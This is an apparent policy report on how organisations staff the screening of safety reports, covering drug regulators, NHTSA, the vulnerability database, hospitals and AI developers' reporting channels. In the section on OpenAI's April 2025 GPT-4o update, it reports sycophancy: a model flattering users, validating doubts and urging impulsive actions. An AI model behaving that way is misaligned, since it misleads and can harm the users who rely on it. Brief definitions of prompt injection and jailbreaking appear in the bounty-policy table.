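In May 2012 the UK medicines regulator (MHRA) reported on a routine inspection of the Swiss drug company Roche. A patient support programme in the United States had collected about 80,000 reports, and nobody had assessed whether Roche should pass them to the EU authorities as suspected adverse reactions. According to the European Medicines Agency, 15,161 of them were reports of a patient's death. Drug Discovery News reported that some dated back to 1997.

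Cheng (2012) explained in *Medicine agency* that the programme helped patients with insurance matters such as reimbursement. According to Chemistry World, the programme's staff had to record every death, whatever the cause, to manage payments and shipments of medicine. Those tasks required no follow-up once a death was recorded, and apparently nobody was assigned to check whether the medicine might have contributed.

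A staff shortage is an unlikely explanation. If the reports had arrived evenly over 15 years, screening each for ten minutes would have taken just over half of one person's time. Screening them all in 2012 would have taken eight or nine people one year. But who was responsible for the reports may not explain everything, because the inspectors also found problems with how Roche had evaluated and reported 23,000 suspected reactions from its own reporting systems, for which safety staff were presumably responsible.

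Many of the medicines treated cancer, so a death did not by itself suggest that the drug was the cause. EMA opened a formal case over 19 medicines in October 2012. A year later, RAPS (2013) reported that regulators had found more unreported events but were not withdrawing any medicine. FDAnews' *EMA Finishes Second Inquiry on Roche’s Pharmacovigilance* reported that the second inquiry identified no new safety concerns.

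The case still took more than five years. A further 1.2 million records from the support programme led to repeat inspections, and in 2015 the High Court in London rejected Roche's challenge to how the MHRA had conducted them, according to European Biotechnology's *Roche does not have to pay US$685m fine*. The European Commission closed the case without penalty in December 2017, satisfied with the company's corrections. The Pharma Letter's *European Commission drops infringement procedure against Roche* (2017) reported that Roche had accepted all the inspection findings.

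Despite the reassuring result, Roche could not safely have ignored the reports, because nobody knew what they contained until somebody assessed them. An AI developer probably has similar records in its refund, sales and account-management teams. It should list every team that hears from users and make one person responsible for checking what those teams hear about harm.

### Serious drug reports that arrived late

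Companies also assess reports but send them too late. *Drug manufacturers' delayed disclosure of serious and unexpected adverse events* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015) studied reports that US rules require within 15 days. It used ten years of FDA data to count the days between when the company received each report and when the FDA did (ECRI, *1 in 10 Serious or Unexpected Drug Events Not Timely Reported*, 2015).

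*Some adverse drug events not reported by manufacturers to FDA* (Medical Xpress, 2015) describes more than 1.6 million reports, of which 160,383 (9.94%) were late. A quarter of the late reports (40,464) concerned a death, and reports of deaths were more likely to be late than other reports.

The two dates show how long a company took but not why. Ma and colleagues thought companies might spend longer verifying deaths, although the rules allow no extra time for this. An overloaded safety team, a sales representative who forgot to forward an email, and a manager who wanted to hide bad news would all produce the same two dates, but only an overloaded team is a reason to hire more people.

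Rita Redberg, the editor of the journal that published the study, blamed weak enforcement. She wrote that companies that reported late had faced no disciplinary action, according to Psychiatric News' *1 in 10 Serious or Unexpected Adverse Drug Events Not Reported*. That could explain why companies were late in general, but not why they were later in reporting deaths, unless they had more to lose by reporting those.

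The data also leave out reports that never reached the FDA and serious reactions that a company wrongly classed as minor. Healio (2015) reported that Ma and colleagues therefore considered their figure an underestimate and called for research into the causes of delay. A developer could learn more from its own records if it noted when each report arrived, when somebody opened, rated and escalated it, and when the notice went out.

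### What UK inspectors found inside drug companies

Inspectors can question staff and read internal records, so they learn more about causes. MHRA inspectors carried out 35 inspections in the year to March 2016, and six of those inspections led to a total of 11 critical findings, the most serious category. The largest share, 28%, concerned supervision and oversight, including by the company and its qualified person (QPPV).

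The following year, MHRA inspectors found a company that lacked the permanently and continuously available QPPV that the law requires. The company could not access its own safety records and had not supported its safety system with audits and staff training. The inspectors treated these problems as one critical failure of resourcing, oversight and management. The law sets no minimum headcount, so they had to judge the company's resources partly by such problems.

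MHRA's *Pharmacovigilance Inspection Metrics Report* for 2017–18 describes another critical finding, at a company whose QPPV did not adequately check whether the company was keeping its promises to reduce its medicines' risks. Appointing a responsible person would have fixed the first company's most obvious fault, but this company already had one and needed to make sure that its QPPV received the information and had time to use it.

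### One person and 330 car complaints a day

The most detailed public account of report screening concerns cars. Starting in February 2014, General Motors (GM) recalled 8.7 million US vehicles because their ignition switch could slip out of position, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. By June 2015, GM's compensation fund had approved 114 death claims. The Secretary of Transportation asked the department's inspector general to find out what the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can require recalls, had known.

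DOT OIG's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA’s Efforts* (2015) reports that one employee read every complaint NHTSA received and forwarded about 10% to eight advanced screeners. Auditors interviewed the screeners, watched this employee work and checked the complaint records. NHTSA had received nearly 78,000 complaints in 2014, or about 330 per working day. He decided on each within seconds, partly because other duties took up half his day. In an eight-hour day, that would leave about 44 seconds per complaint, and spending two minutes on each would have taken 11 hours.

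Each of the eight advanced screeners received about four complaints a day, although they also had to research them and propose investigations. The worst shortage was therefore at the first stage, where a mistake was also least likely to be noticed. The first screener had no formal guidance, and the division chief called his own supervision of the screener "minimal".

Some staff lacked the knowledge to judge what they read, so more time would not have been enough. Three screeners who handled airbag complaints had no training in airbags, and NHTSA had originally hired one of them to review child seats. Between early 2013 and the recall, drivers sent 926 complaints about the affected GM models. The first screener forwarded 27, including 11 that alleged the front airbags had failed to open. The advanced screeners took none of those 11 further. In 2007, two employees had reviewed a file in which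 a Wisconsin state trooper named the ignition switch as a possible cause of a fatal airbag failure, but neither noted it.

NHTSA also lost track of warnings that its staff had recognised. In November 2007 a panel declined to investigate the airbag failures but wanted somebody to monitor them. The screener assigned to do this left in 2008, and the division chief did not reassign the task. In 2010 two employees read the findings on another fatal crash, and neither reported them. One told the auditors that screening for safety issues was not his responsibility.

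In 2012, GM began sending NHTSA most of its documents in a newer file format that the agency's text-sorting program could not read. Staff reviewed only one of 13 potentially relevant GM reports before the recall, and did not notice the format problem until afterwards. A developer that sorts reports automatically should therefore count the reports entering and leaving the program, and have somebody explain any difference.

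About 70% of the investigations that NHTSA opened in 2011 and 2012 led to recalls, partly because the agency preferred cases that were likely to succeed. One screener did not propose investigating a hood that flew open while the vehicle was moving, because earlier proposals about hood latches had been unsuccessful. Formal investigations are expensive, so NHTSA could not have accepted as high a share of false alarms as EMA does when it reviews potential drug signals. Still, a team that opens only near-certain cases will miss some dangerous ones.

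### What changed at NHTSA

NHTSA accepted all 17 of the auditors' recommendations and stopped relying on one reader. By 2020 the division responsible for each manufacturer was reading complaints about that manufacturer's vehicles every day, according to NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020). In 2019 NHTSA found that 43% of 75,267 complaints needed further substantive review, whereas the old system had forwarded about 10%.

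NHTSA also increased the full-time staff in its main defect divisions from 54 in 2016 to 88 in 2021, according to DOT OIG's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023). But investigations remained slow. Auditors sampled 27 investigations from 2018 and 2019, and 26 had missed their targets. Preliminary evaluations, which should take 120 days, had been open for an average of 617 days. Those from 2021 averaged 296 days, but half of that year's sample was still open, so the final average will be higher.

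Staff blamed a surge in correspondence, slow approvals and the time managers needed to word refusals tactfully. They also had to search several unconnected databases. Of 182 potential defects under review, 41% had no priority score, including some that involved fires and fuel leaks. Adding staff to read reports could not fix these problems unless managers also changed how the office made and recorded decisions.

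According to Insurance Journal (2023), NHTSA's deputy administrator, Sophie Shulman, replied that missing internal deadlines did not show that the agency's safety work was insufficient, because it holds manufacturers to account without waiting for investigations to close. The recall figures give her some support. NHTSA oversaw 966 recalls in 2019 but opened only 88 formal investigations, often because manufacturers agreed to act first. Her reply does not address the missing scores, without which staff could not reliably tell which cases to handle first.

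In 2023, NHTSA wanted 26 more people for its defects office. The whole agency has since shrunk from a peak of 790 employees in 2024 to 554 in January 2026, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026).

### The backlog at the National Vulnerability Database

The National Vulnerability Database shows how quickly a working system can fall behind. Contractors add the details that make its entries on software flaws useful. By July 2022, managers at NIST knew that the existing contractor could not compete for the next contract, because NIST had reserved it for small businesses and a larger company had bought the contractor. The old contract lapsed in February 2024 with no replacement, and processing almost stopped.

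Commerce OIG's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) found that NIST signed a new contract in May 2024, but the new analysts were not fully trained until November. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had meanwhile stopped paying for about half the database's budget.

NIST promised in May 2024 to clear the backlog by the end of September. The evaluators calculated that this would have required processing about 6,200 entries a month. NIST has never processed more than 5,000 in a month, and could have reached only about 5,300 if every analyst had been trained and working on nothing else. A simple staffing calculation would have shown this shortfall before NIST made the promise. The backlog grew from about 13,000 entries in June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025.

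NIST was also slow to process urgent entries. It did not process 34% of the 226 actively exploited flaws that the evaluators checked within one weekday, a limit the evaluators chose. CISA had started adding much of the same information in May 2024, but NIST did not use it until March 2025 because its system could not show who had done the work. The two agencies duplicated at least 21,000 tasks.

The evaluators also tested how consistently people rate severity. Two of their cybersecurity specialists independently rated the same 69 flaws and gave identical ratings to only eight. NIST objected that its own analysts train for several months and double-check every score. Even so, the test suggests that AI developers would be taking a risk if they let a single untrained screener decide how serious a report is.

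NIST accepted the recommendations but called the evaluation unfair. Its lawyers argued that the evaluators had overlooked the agency's legal duties, such as having to score flaws in open-source software, and had given too little attention to the surge in reports that came with AI. The evaluators answered that the laws do not prescribe how to run the database. The legal duties help explain why NIST kept producing its own scores, but not why it let a contract lapse despite more than 18 months' notice.

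The evaluators expected new vulnerabilities to pass 60,000 in 2026, but the total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*. That is more than 9,000 a month, well above what a full team could have processed in 2024. NIST has set aside most of the old backlog, and in August it asked experts how AI could help, with answers due by 13 October, according to todb (2026) in *Simmering in the hot alphabet soup of vuln management*.

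### Do hospitals collect too many reports?

Hospital staff usually know where to send a report, and they send many. Carl Macrae, who studies safety in healthcare and aviation, argued in *The problem with incident reporting* (2016) that hospitals had copied aviation's reporting systems without enough of the investigation that makes them useful. He said hospitals treated a large number of reports as a success in itself, so they collected too many and did too little with them. Macrae wanted hospitals to concentrate on the reports that reveal something new and investigate those properly.

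Mitchell and colleagues interviewed 11 patient safety experts for *Patient safety incident reporting* (2016). The experts said that reports were poorly processed, too little visible action followed, and doctors were not involved enough. Eleven interviews cannot show how common these problems are, but the experts' complaints match what auditors found in other fields.

Macrae seems right that the number of reports is a poor measure of safety. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell et al., 2015) found no association between reporting rates and death rates. Defenders of wide reporting reply that a high count can be a sign of trust. *Trends in healthcare incident reporting* (Hutchinson et al., 2009) found that English hospitals with higher reporting rates tended to score better in staff surveys about safety culture.

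The better defence is that a large collection of reports can reveal rare dangers that no single hospital would recognise. In England, national clinical staff review reports of death and severe harm and can warn every hospital without investigating most of the other reports. England's Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, published in 2022, also gives hospitals more freedom to choose which incidents to investigate in depth. England has thus accepted much of the criticism about follow-through while continuing to collect reports widely.

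An AI developer can do the same if it limits the number of investigations, not the number of people who may report. It should then measure how many reports led to a change, because a rising count of reports could mean more trust, more harm or a more visible feedback button.

### Which failures more staff would have prevented

| What was missing | Where investigators or critics found it | Would more staff have helped? |
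|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Roche's patient programme; the airbag problem nobody monitored after 2008 | Not unless somebody assigned them the work |
| Capacity | NHTSA's first screener; the vulnerability database after its contract lapsed | Yes, if they arrived trained and in time |
| Expertise | NHTSA's airbag screeners | Only if they understood airbags |
| Follow-through | NHTSA's slow investigations; hospital reports that led to no action | Only if they could investigate, decide or make repairs |

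The table omits the late drug reports because nobody knows why they were late. NHTSA appears in every row. Hiring ten more first screeners there in 2007, with no other change, would have sent more airbag complaints to people who did not know when airbags should open.

These cases cannot show how common each failure is, because investigators mostly look where they expect trouble. The first NHTSA audit followed a deadly defect. UK drug inspectors choose companies by risk, and 14 of their 32 inspections in 2021–22 followed earlier critical findings or intelligence, according to MHRA. Even with companies chosen by risk, 29 of the 35 inspections in 2015–16 produced no critical finding.

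Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. The auditors already knew the switch was defective when they found the state trooper's report. NHTSA's staff had received about 2,000 death and injury reports on the recalled GM models over a decade. Other agencies may have relied on a single screener and missed nothing, but nobody had a reason to audit them.

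## How AI developers receive reports and staff the work today

Auditors could explain what went wrong at Roche and NHTSA because they questioned staff and read internal records. Outsiders studying how an AI developer handles reports have to rely mainly on its published policies, reporting forms and survey answers. These sources describe fairly well how the developer receives reports, but contain much less about who reads them and almost nothing about how many people do that work.

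### Which reports companies accept

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined how 264 companies that sell AI products deal with reports of security flaws. Of these companies, 36% had no public channel for such reports, 8% gave only a contact address, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and 40% ran a bug bounty. Among companies that develop models, only 8% had no channel.

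Only 18% of the 264 companies mentioned AI in their reporting rules. Those that did usually accepted reports of problems that resemble ordinary security flaws, but they were divided on whether to accept reports of bad answers.

| Problem | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (planting instructions in text that the AI reads) | 10 | 4 |
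| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (wording a request so that the model ignores its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (a false answer presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

A security team would probably classify the methotrexate answer as harmful output or a hallucination, and most policies that mention either would exclude the report.

Companies gave practical reasons for these exclusions. Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. Meta excluded problems that nobody can reproduce consistently, and OpenAI excluded those it cannot fix directly. Such limits make sense for a programme that pays for each report and employs security specialists to read them. But the hospital pharmacist in the methotrexate case wrote to the security address, so the outcome would depend on whether a security worker forwarded an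 out-of-scope email to someone with medical knowledge.

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database. Most of the incidents involved unsafe content, but the policies focused on technical weaknesses, so the channels with the clearest rules and the quickest promised replies cover a minority of publicly known harm.

Of the policies that mention AI, 65% set out when the company will respond, compared with 31% of the others. The promised response times range from as soon as possible to "within 90 days". By comparison, the longest limit for a first report under the EU's Code of Practice is 15 days.

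At least one developer has since widened its rules. In March, OpenAI (2026) announced a second bounty, for safety problems that do not count as security flaws. It covers, for example, AI agents that take harmful actions and outside text that hijacks a user's agent in at least half of attempts. OpenAI still excludes jailbreaks, though it sometimes runs private bounties for particular kinds, such as those involving biological risks. It will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix.

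The methotrexate answer might qualify under that last rule. If OpenAI applied its test for hijacked agents to medical advice, the answer would fail because it appeared in only 30 of 200 runs. An answer that could kill a patient is worth investigating even if it appears only 15% of the time, so a developer should not use one reproduction threshold for every kind of harm.

### What the forms ask for

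Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws or incidents, including those of developers, security bodies and public databases. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. The demands on reporters vary considerably across six of the forms.

| Form | Required fields | All fields | Allows anonymity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security bounty | 4 | 7 | No |
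| Anthropic, security reports | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| OpenAI, harmful content | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |
| Google, AI bounty | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI | 15 | 53 | No |

The people who send reports wanted short forms, while the people who receive them wanted enough detail to reproduce and rank the problem. A long form might have deterred the methotrexate patient's daughter from reporting at all, but a short one leaves intake staff to write back for missing details. In the Bayer trial, fewer than half of such letters got an answer.

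A reporting form with many fields can still omit details that recipients need. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know whether the reporter has already published the flaw or is about to, because publication makes it more urgent. Only Google and the CERT Coordination Center, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, ask about this on their forms.

Of the 12 systems, only Anthropic's, CERT's and the AI Incident Database allow anonymous reports. Anonymity protects an employee or a researcher who fears a lawsuit, but if a report omits the model version, staff may have nobody to ask. Eight systems coordinate with other organisations and nine provide for public disclosure. OpenAI's content form, the only developer form in the comparison meant for safety incidents, offers neither anonymity, coordination nor public disclosure.

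Reporters also have trouble finding the right form. Many of the AI researchers whom Longpre and colleagues spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or did not know which one suited a particular flaw. Google divides attacks that use prompts into four categories, accepts three of them in its bounty and sends content violations elsewhere. If specialists struggle to find the right channel, the daughter is unlikely to choose correctly. The developer therefore needs intake staff who can move a report from one channel to another without asking her to start again.

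Images of child sexual abuse need a separate procedure because possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime. Few of the reporting systems warn users about this. A developer needs a trained person to handle such material and a form that stops people from uploading it to a general inbox.

### From a coordination centre to a routing tool

In 2025 Longpre and 33 co-authors proposed a fuller system for dealing with flaws that outsiders find. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise its four parts:

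- **A standard flaw report**, which records the system, the time, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the policy it violates. For bad answers, it should also include how often they appear.
- **Safe harbour**, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the company's rules.
- **Flaw bounties** that cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security.
- **A Disclosure Coordination Center**, which would receive reports, sort them, send them to everyone affected and decide how long to keep sensitive ones private.

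Some companies already do part of what the proposal asks. Piao and colleagues found a safe-harbour clause in 67% of the policies that mention AI and 18% of the rest. The proposal also asks companies for a reporting system that lets anonymous reporters stay in contact while the developer reproduces and fixes the flaw. The plain email address that many companies offer is poorly suited to that.

The coordination centre would change staffing the most. If a flaw affected twelve models, the centre's staff could check the report once before sending it to the developers, which would save each developer some screening. But somebody would have to pay for the centre and trust it with dangerous information.

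FLARE-AI, the shared form that Longpre and colleagues built, does the sending without the checking. It works as follows:

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the third stops the report and brings up guidance on which authorities to contact.
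2. The form shows only the questions that fit those answers. Six fields are compulsory and up to 30 are available.
3. The software suggests recipients, such as the developers of the affected models, security agencies and incident databases.
4. The reporter edits the list, then downloads the report or sends it. By default the system keeps no copy.

Each report from the tool is in a structured format that other software can read, so a developer could load it straight into its own case system. The tool could also save reporters a lot of time: *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that notifying a dozen organisations separately can take a day or more. At the tool's release in July, however, only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports, and delivery was not yet fully working.

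The recipient handles everything after intake, from checking whether a report is valid to fixing the problem. Its staff also have to prepare any legal notice, because FLARE-AI does not format reports for regulators such as the EU's AI Office.

The tool could even increase the total work. If one report goes to twelve developers and each spends six hours on it, the industry spends 72 hours. That is worthwhile if all twelve models give the dangerous answer, but wasteful if the reporter selected every developer just in case. Curl's maintainers found that once reports become easy to produce, even accurate ones can exhaust a team. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to measure how the tool affects the number of reports and the speed of triage.

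Security researchers tested early versions of the form by using it to report real flaws they had found before. But the seven groups of experts consulted did not include ordinary users, and most of the organisations were North American or European. It is still unknown whether someone like the daughter would find the form or finish it.

### Channels and roles at seven developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most systematic outside assessment of the large developers. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce risks from AI, had seven experts grade nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. The Index has no separate grade for how companies handle user reports. Its governance grade, shown below, covers company structure and whistleblower protection.

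The table draws on the Index, the companies' documents and the two studies above. Much of the bounty information dates from 2025. A company may have published something on a point even where the table shows a dash.

| Company | Channels and limits | Safety roles | Published figures | Governance grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In-product reports, content form, EU form for illegal content, security bounty, safety bounty | Heads of Safety Systems and Alignment; bounty teams sort bounty reports | 409 rewarded security flaws in three years; 126,597 child-safety reports sent in six months | C |
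| Anthropic | Security form; also invites reports of "model safety concerns" | Responsible Scaling Officer | — | B |
| Google | AI bounty; separate channels for abuse, content violations and illegal content | — | — | C- (Google DeepMind) |
| Meta | Bug bounty; excludes AI problems that testers cannot reproduce consistently | Preparedness, red-teaming and alignment team; AI security team | — | D+ |
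| Microsoft | Bounty with a separate severity scale for AI flaws | — | — | Not graded |
| xAI | — | — | — | F |
| Z.ai (China) | — | Safety Center | "10+" technical staff | F |

**OpenAI** receives reports through at least five channels. Its two bounty teams can pass reports to each other, but the announcement of the safety bounty does not mention transfers from the forms that ordinary users fill in. In its guidance on EU rules for online services, OpenAI says it aims to respond to user queries in a "timely and proportionate manner". It says only that it reviews reports of illegal content in line with the law and its own policies, and neither statement commits it to a set number of days.

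In the Index's survey, OpenAI named Johannes Heidecke as head of Safety Systems and Mia Glaese as head of Alignment. Both lead research teams, and OpenAI did not say in its answer that either is responsible for reports from the public. It also described incident plans with response leads, escalation thresholds and on-call rotas across research, engineering, safety, legal, communications and policy. These cover most of the functions needed to handle the methotrexate report, but OpenAI did not mention medical staff.

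**Anthropic** has the role closest to drug safety's qualified person (QPPV). Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) oversees how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work gets "sufficient resources". The RSO also approves decisions to develop or deploy models, a power over the product that a QPPV lacks. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, became RSO in 2024.

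The officer's remit is narrower than a QPPV's. The policy covers catastrophic risks, such as AI that helps someone make biological weapons, so a wrong methotrexate dose falls outside it. Reports to the officer under the policy come from staff who think the company has broken it. Staff can choose between recipients, at least one of whom is an executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, the recipients must include a board member. The company must investigate promptly, document what it finds and update the board every quarter. A developer could adopt nearly all of these rules for reports from the public.

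The Index recommends that Google DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer because it needs a clearer decision-maker. The reviewers could not tell which body inside the company could halt a deployment independently of its leaders. They also objected that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal Safety Advisory Group.

The reviewers found no defined decision-maker at **xAI** and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. xAI did not answer the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), so the reviewers may have missed staff the company has never described.

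### Emergency cover

The survey also listed five elements of an emergency response, including a written plan with a named incident commander and a 24-hour rota, a live drill in the past year, and a tested ability to undo a model release within 12 hours. Z.ai ticked all five. OpenAI and Anthropic ticked none and instead described their arrangements or linked to documents. The published answers from Google DeepMind and Meta are blank.

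Z.ai's ticked boxes don't show that it is the best prepared, because a company can tick a box without evidence. The reviewers credited Z.ai with some meaningful infrastructure for incidents, but it has no published safety framework, and they gave it an F for governance. OpenAI's longer answer at least includes an example that outsiders can check, its withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in 2025.

Z.ai was also the only company to give a number in the survey for its technical staff working on safety. It answered "10+", for a team that mainly prevents jailbreaks and builds safety filters. By the earlier estimates for night cover, ten people could keep one person on call at all times but could not easily also staff a desk around the clock.

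### Report volumes

The largest published count is of child-safety reports. Companies send these to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US clearing house that passes them to the police.

| First half of | CyberTipline reports from OpenAI |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 947 |
| 2025 | 75,027 |
| 2026 | 126,597 |

The latest figure comes from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page and the earlier two from Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. All three figures count reports that OpenAI sent, not complaints it received. OpenAI says in its notes to the 2025 figures that it may file several reports about one user or one image, and that supplementary reports count too. Growth in users, new features and better detection could all have contributed to the rise, so the figures do not measure how much abuse took place. OpenAI's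 reports are also a small part of the total. The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports from all sources in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026).

The 2026 figure comes to about 4,900 reports a week. If a person spent five minutes on each, the work would take about 17 people at 30 productive hours a week and 80% utilisation. It could take far fewer if software prepares most reports, or more if reviewers look at many items that turn out to be harmless. The increase matters more for planning, because a team that was the right size in early 2024 would have faced about 79 times as many reports a year later.

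The security bounty is much smaller. OpenAI rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. That is about 12 a month, but staff also had to read the reports that earned nothing. If 5% to 15% of reports were valid, as at curl, staff would have read roughly 80 to 230 a month. A bounty team of a few people might manage that, depending on how long each false report takes to disprove.

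OpenAI also received 794 government requests for user data in the first half of 2026. Twenty-eight of these were emergencies, or about one a week. An on-call rota can handle that volume, but it has to include someone with legal authority to release data.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish regular reports on how they act on users' notices and complaints, and on the people and software they use to moderate content. OpenAI publishes such reports. Because they cover only moderation, even a complete count of moderators would leave out much of the staff needed to handle the methotrexate report, such as an engineer who reproduces the dangerous medical answer.

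### Whether the processes run as written

A policy can be accurate when a company publishes it and still be a poor guide to how the company handles reports. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its scaling policy, it found that it had finished one round of model tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) judges that the lapses posed minimal risk and that it needed a better process for tracking compliance. Although these lapses concerned testing rather than incoming reports, outsiders could not have learned of them from the policy itself, and a company with more embarrassing results might not have published them.

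The rules also change quickly. Anthropic issued four versions of the policy between February and May 2026. Staff who handle reports have to keep up with these changes, and an outside reader may be judging a process the company has already replaced.

Of the nine companies in the Index, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Even the best policies scored at or near zero on parts of how reports are handled after they arrive, including investigation standards and quality checks. The reviewers also had some evidence of how companies behaved in practice, and found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. These findings concern reports from employees, who know the company and can press for an answer. Members of the public have less leverage, so there is little reason to assume that their reports fare better.

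People can also test a reporting channel by using it. *ChatGPT’s reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns* (Brandstätter, 2025) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, did field research on ChatGPT's reporting system and concluded that it fell short of baseline expectations. The group campaigns against online platforms, and OpenAI has since added a channel, but such testing can reveal failures that reading a policy would not.

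Auditors could do it more thoroughly. Anthropic's policy provides for an outside review about once a year of whether the company followed it, and the signatories of the White House accord have until 31 December to hire external safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). With the company's consent, an auditor could send realistic test reports through every public channel, some of them at night and some as badly worded as the daughter's. The auditor could then check the company's internal records for how long each report took to reach a person who understood it, and whether that person could get anything changed.

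## Cases in which AI developers received or missed warnings

Until auditors run such tests, public incidents are the best evidence of how developers respond to warnings. Six incidents from 2025 and 2026 are documented in enough detail to compare. In four, people at the company knew about a danger before the worst of it happened, but those who could act either did not hear about it or decided not to act. In the other two, both at Anthropic, nobody at the company noticed the problem for weeks or months.

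### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

In March 2025, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received a run of puzzling emails from users of earlier versions of ChatGPT, The New York Times reported that November. The users said ChatGPT had understood them as no person ever had, or had explained mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the emails to senior colleagues and asked them to look into the matter. OpenAI did not mention the emails in its account of the April update, so it is unclear whether anyone who approved the release had read them.

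The next warning came from OpenAI's own testers. Before the release, the company ran automated tests, let a small number of users try the update, and had experienced staff talk to it at length. The automated tests looked good and the users liked the new version. Some of the staff said it "felt" slightly off, but they described a change in tone and style, not sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. The people deciding on the release weighed the testers' doubts against the favourable results and went ahead, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

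After that, the company moved quickly. It completed the release on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday staff could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The first fix came three days after the release began. At that point, a drug company would still have had 12 days to file its first report.

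More people reading complaints would not have prevented the release, because users in the trial had few complaints, and people who enjoy flattery tend to approve of it. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it now thinks this made the problem worse. Only the testers were responsible for noticing behavior that users liked but should not have been given.

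OpenAI promised that behaviour problems could block future releases, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the metrics looked good. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned an optional early trial for users willing to give feedback. Such problems could affect many people: OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week at the time. But the company did not name a person or team with the power to block a release, so a tester with the same vague doubt would still have to persuade whoever wanted to launch.

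### The account flagged before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. The victims were the attacker's mother and stepbrother, a teacher, and five children at a local school, according to the German broadcaster DW (2026). OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account about eight months earlier.

In June 2025, an automated system flagged posts about gun violence that the user had written over several days and passed them to staff, The Decoder reported. About a dozen employees discussed whether to tell the Canadian police. Some wanted to, but managers decided against it and only closed the account. Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the activity did not meet its threshold for a referral to the police.

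The Decoder quoted that threshold as a "credible and imminent risk" of serious physical harm to others, while The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, quoted it as a "credible or imminent plan". The difference could have decided the case, because under the stricter first version, staff who believed the posts would still have had no grounds for a referral unless the user seemed about to act. The attack came eight months later, so managers may have applied that version correctly.

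There are good reasons to set a high threshold for referring users to the police. People write violent fiction, vent, and ask about crimes they don't intend to commit. If OpenAI had referred one in every 100,000 of its 500 million weekly users, police would have received 5,000 referrals a week, nearly all of them about harmless people. People can get hurt when armed officers visit. Users who expect the company to call the police may also stop confiding in a chatbot that could have directed them to help.

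These reasons are weaker for an account that a dozen people had already discussed. By then the company had done most of the labor-intensive sorting, and it took the posts seriously enough to ban the user. A ban protects the company's product, but nobody near the user learns from it that something may be wrong. This ban also failed to keep the user away, because the attacker opened a second account, as OpenAI later disclosed.

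Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. Police had already visited the home over mental health concerns, so they might have treated the posts as part of a known problem or as a reason to respond differently.

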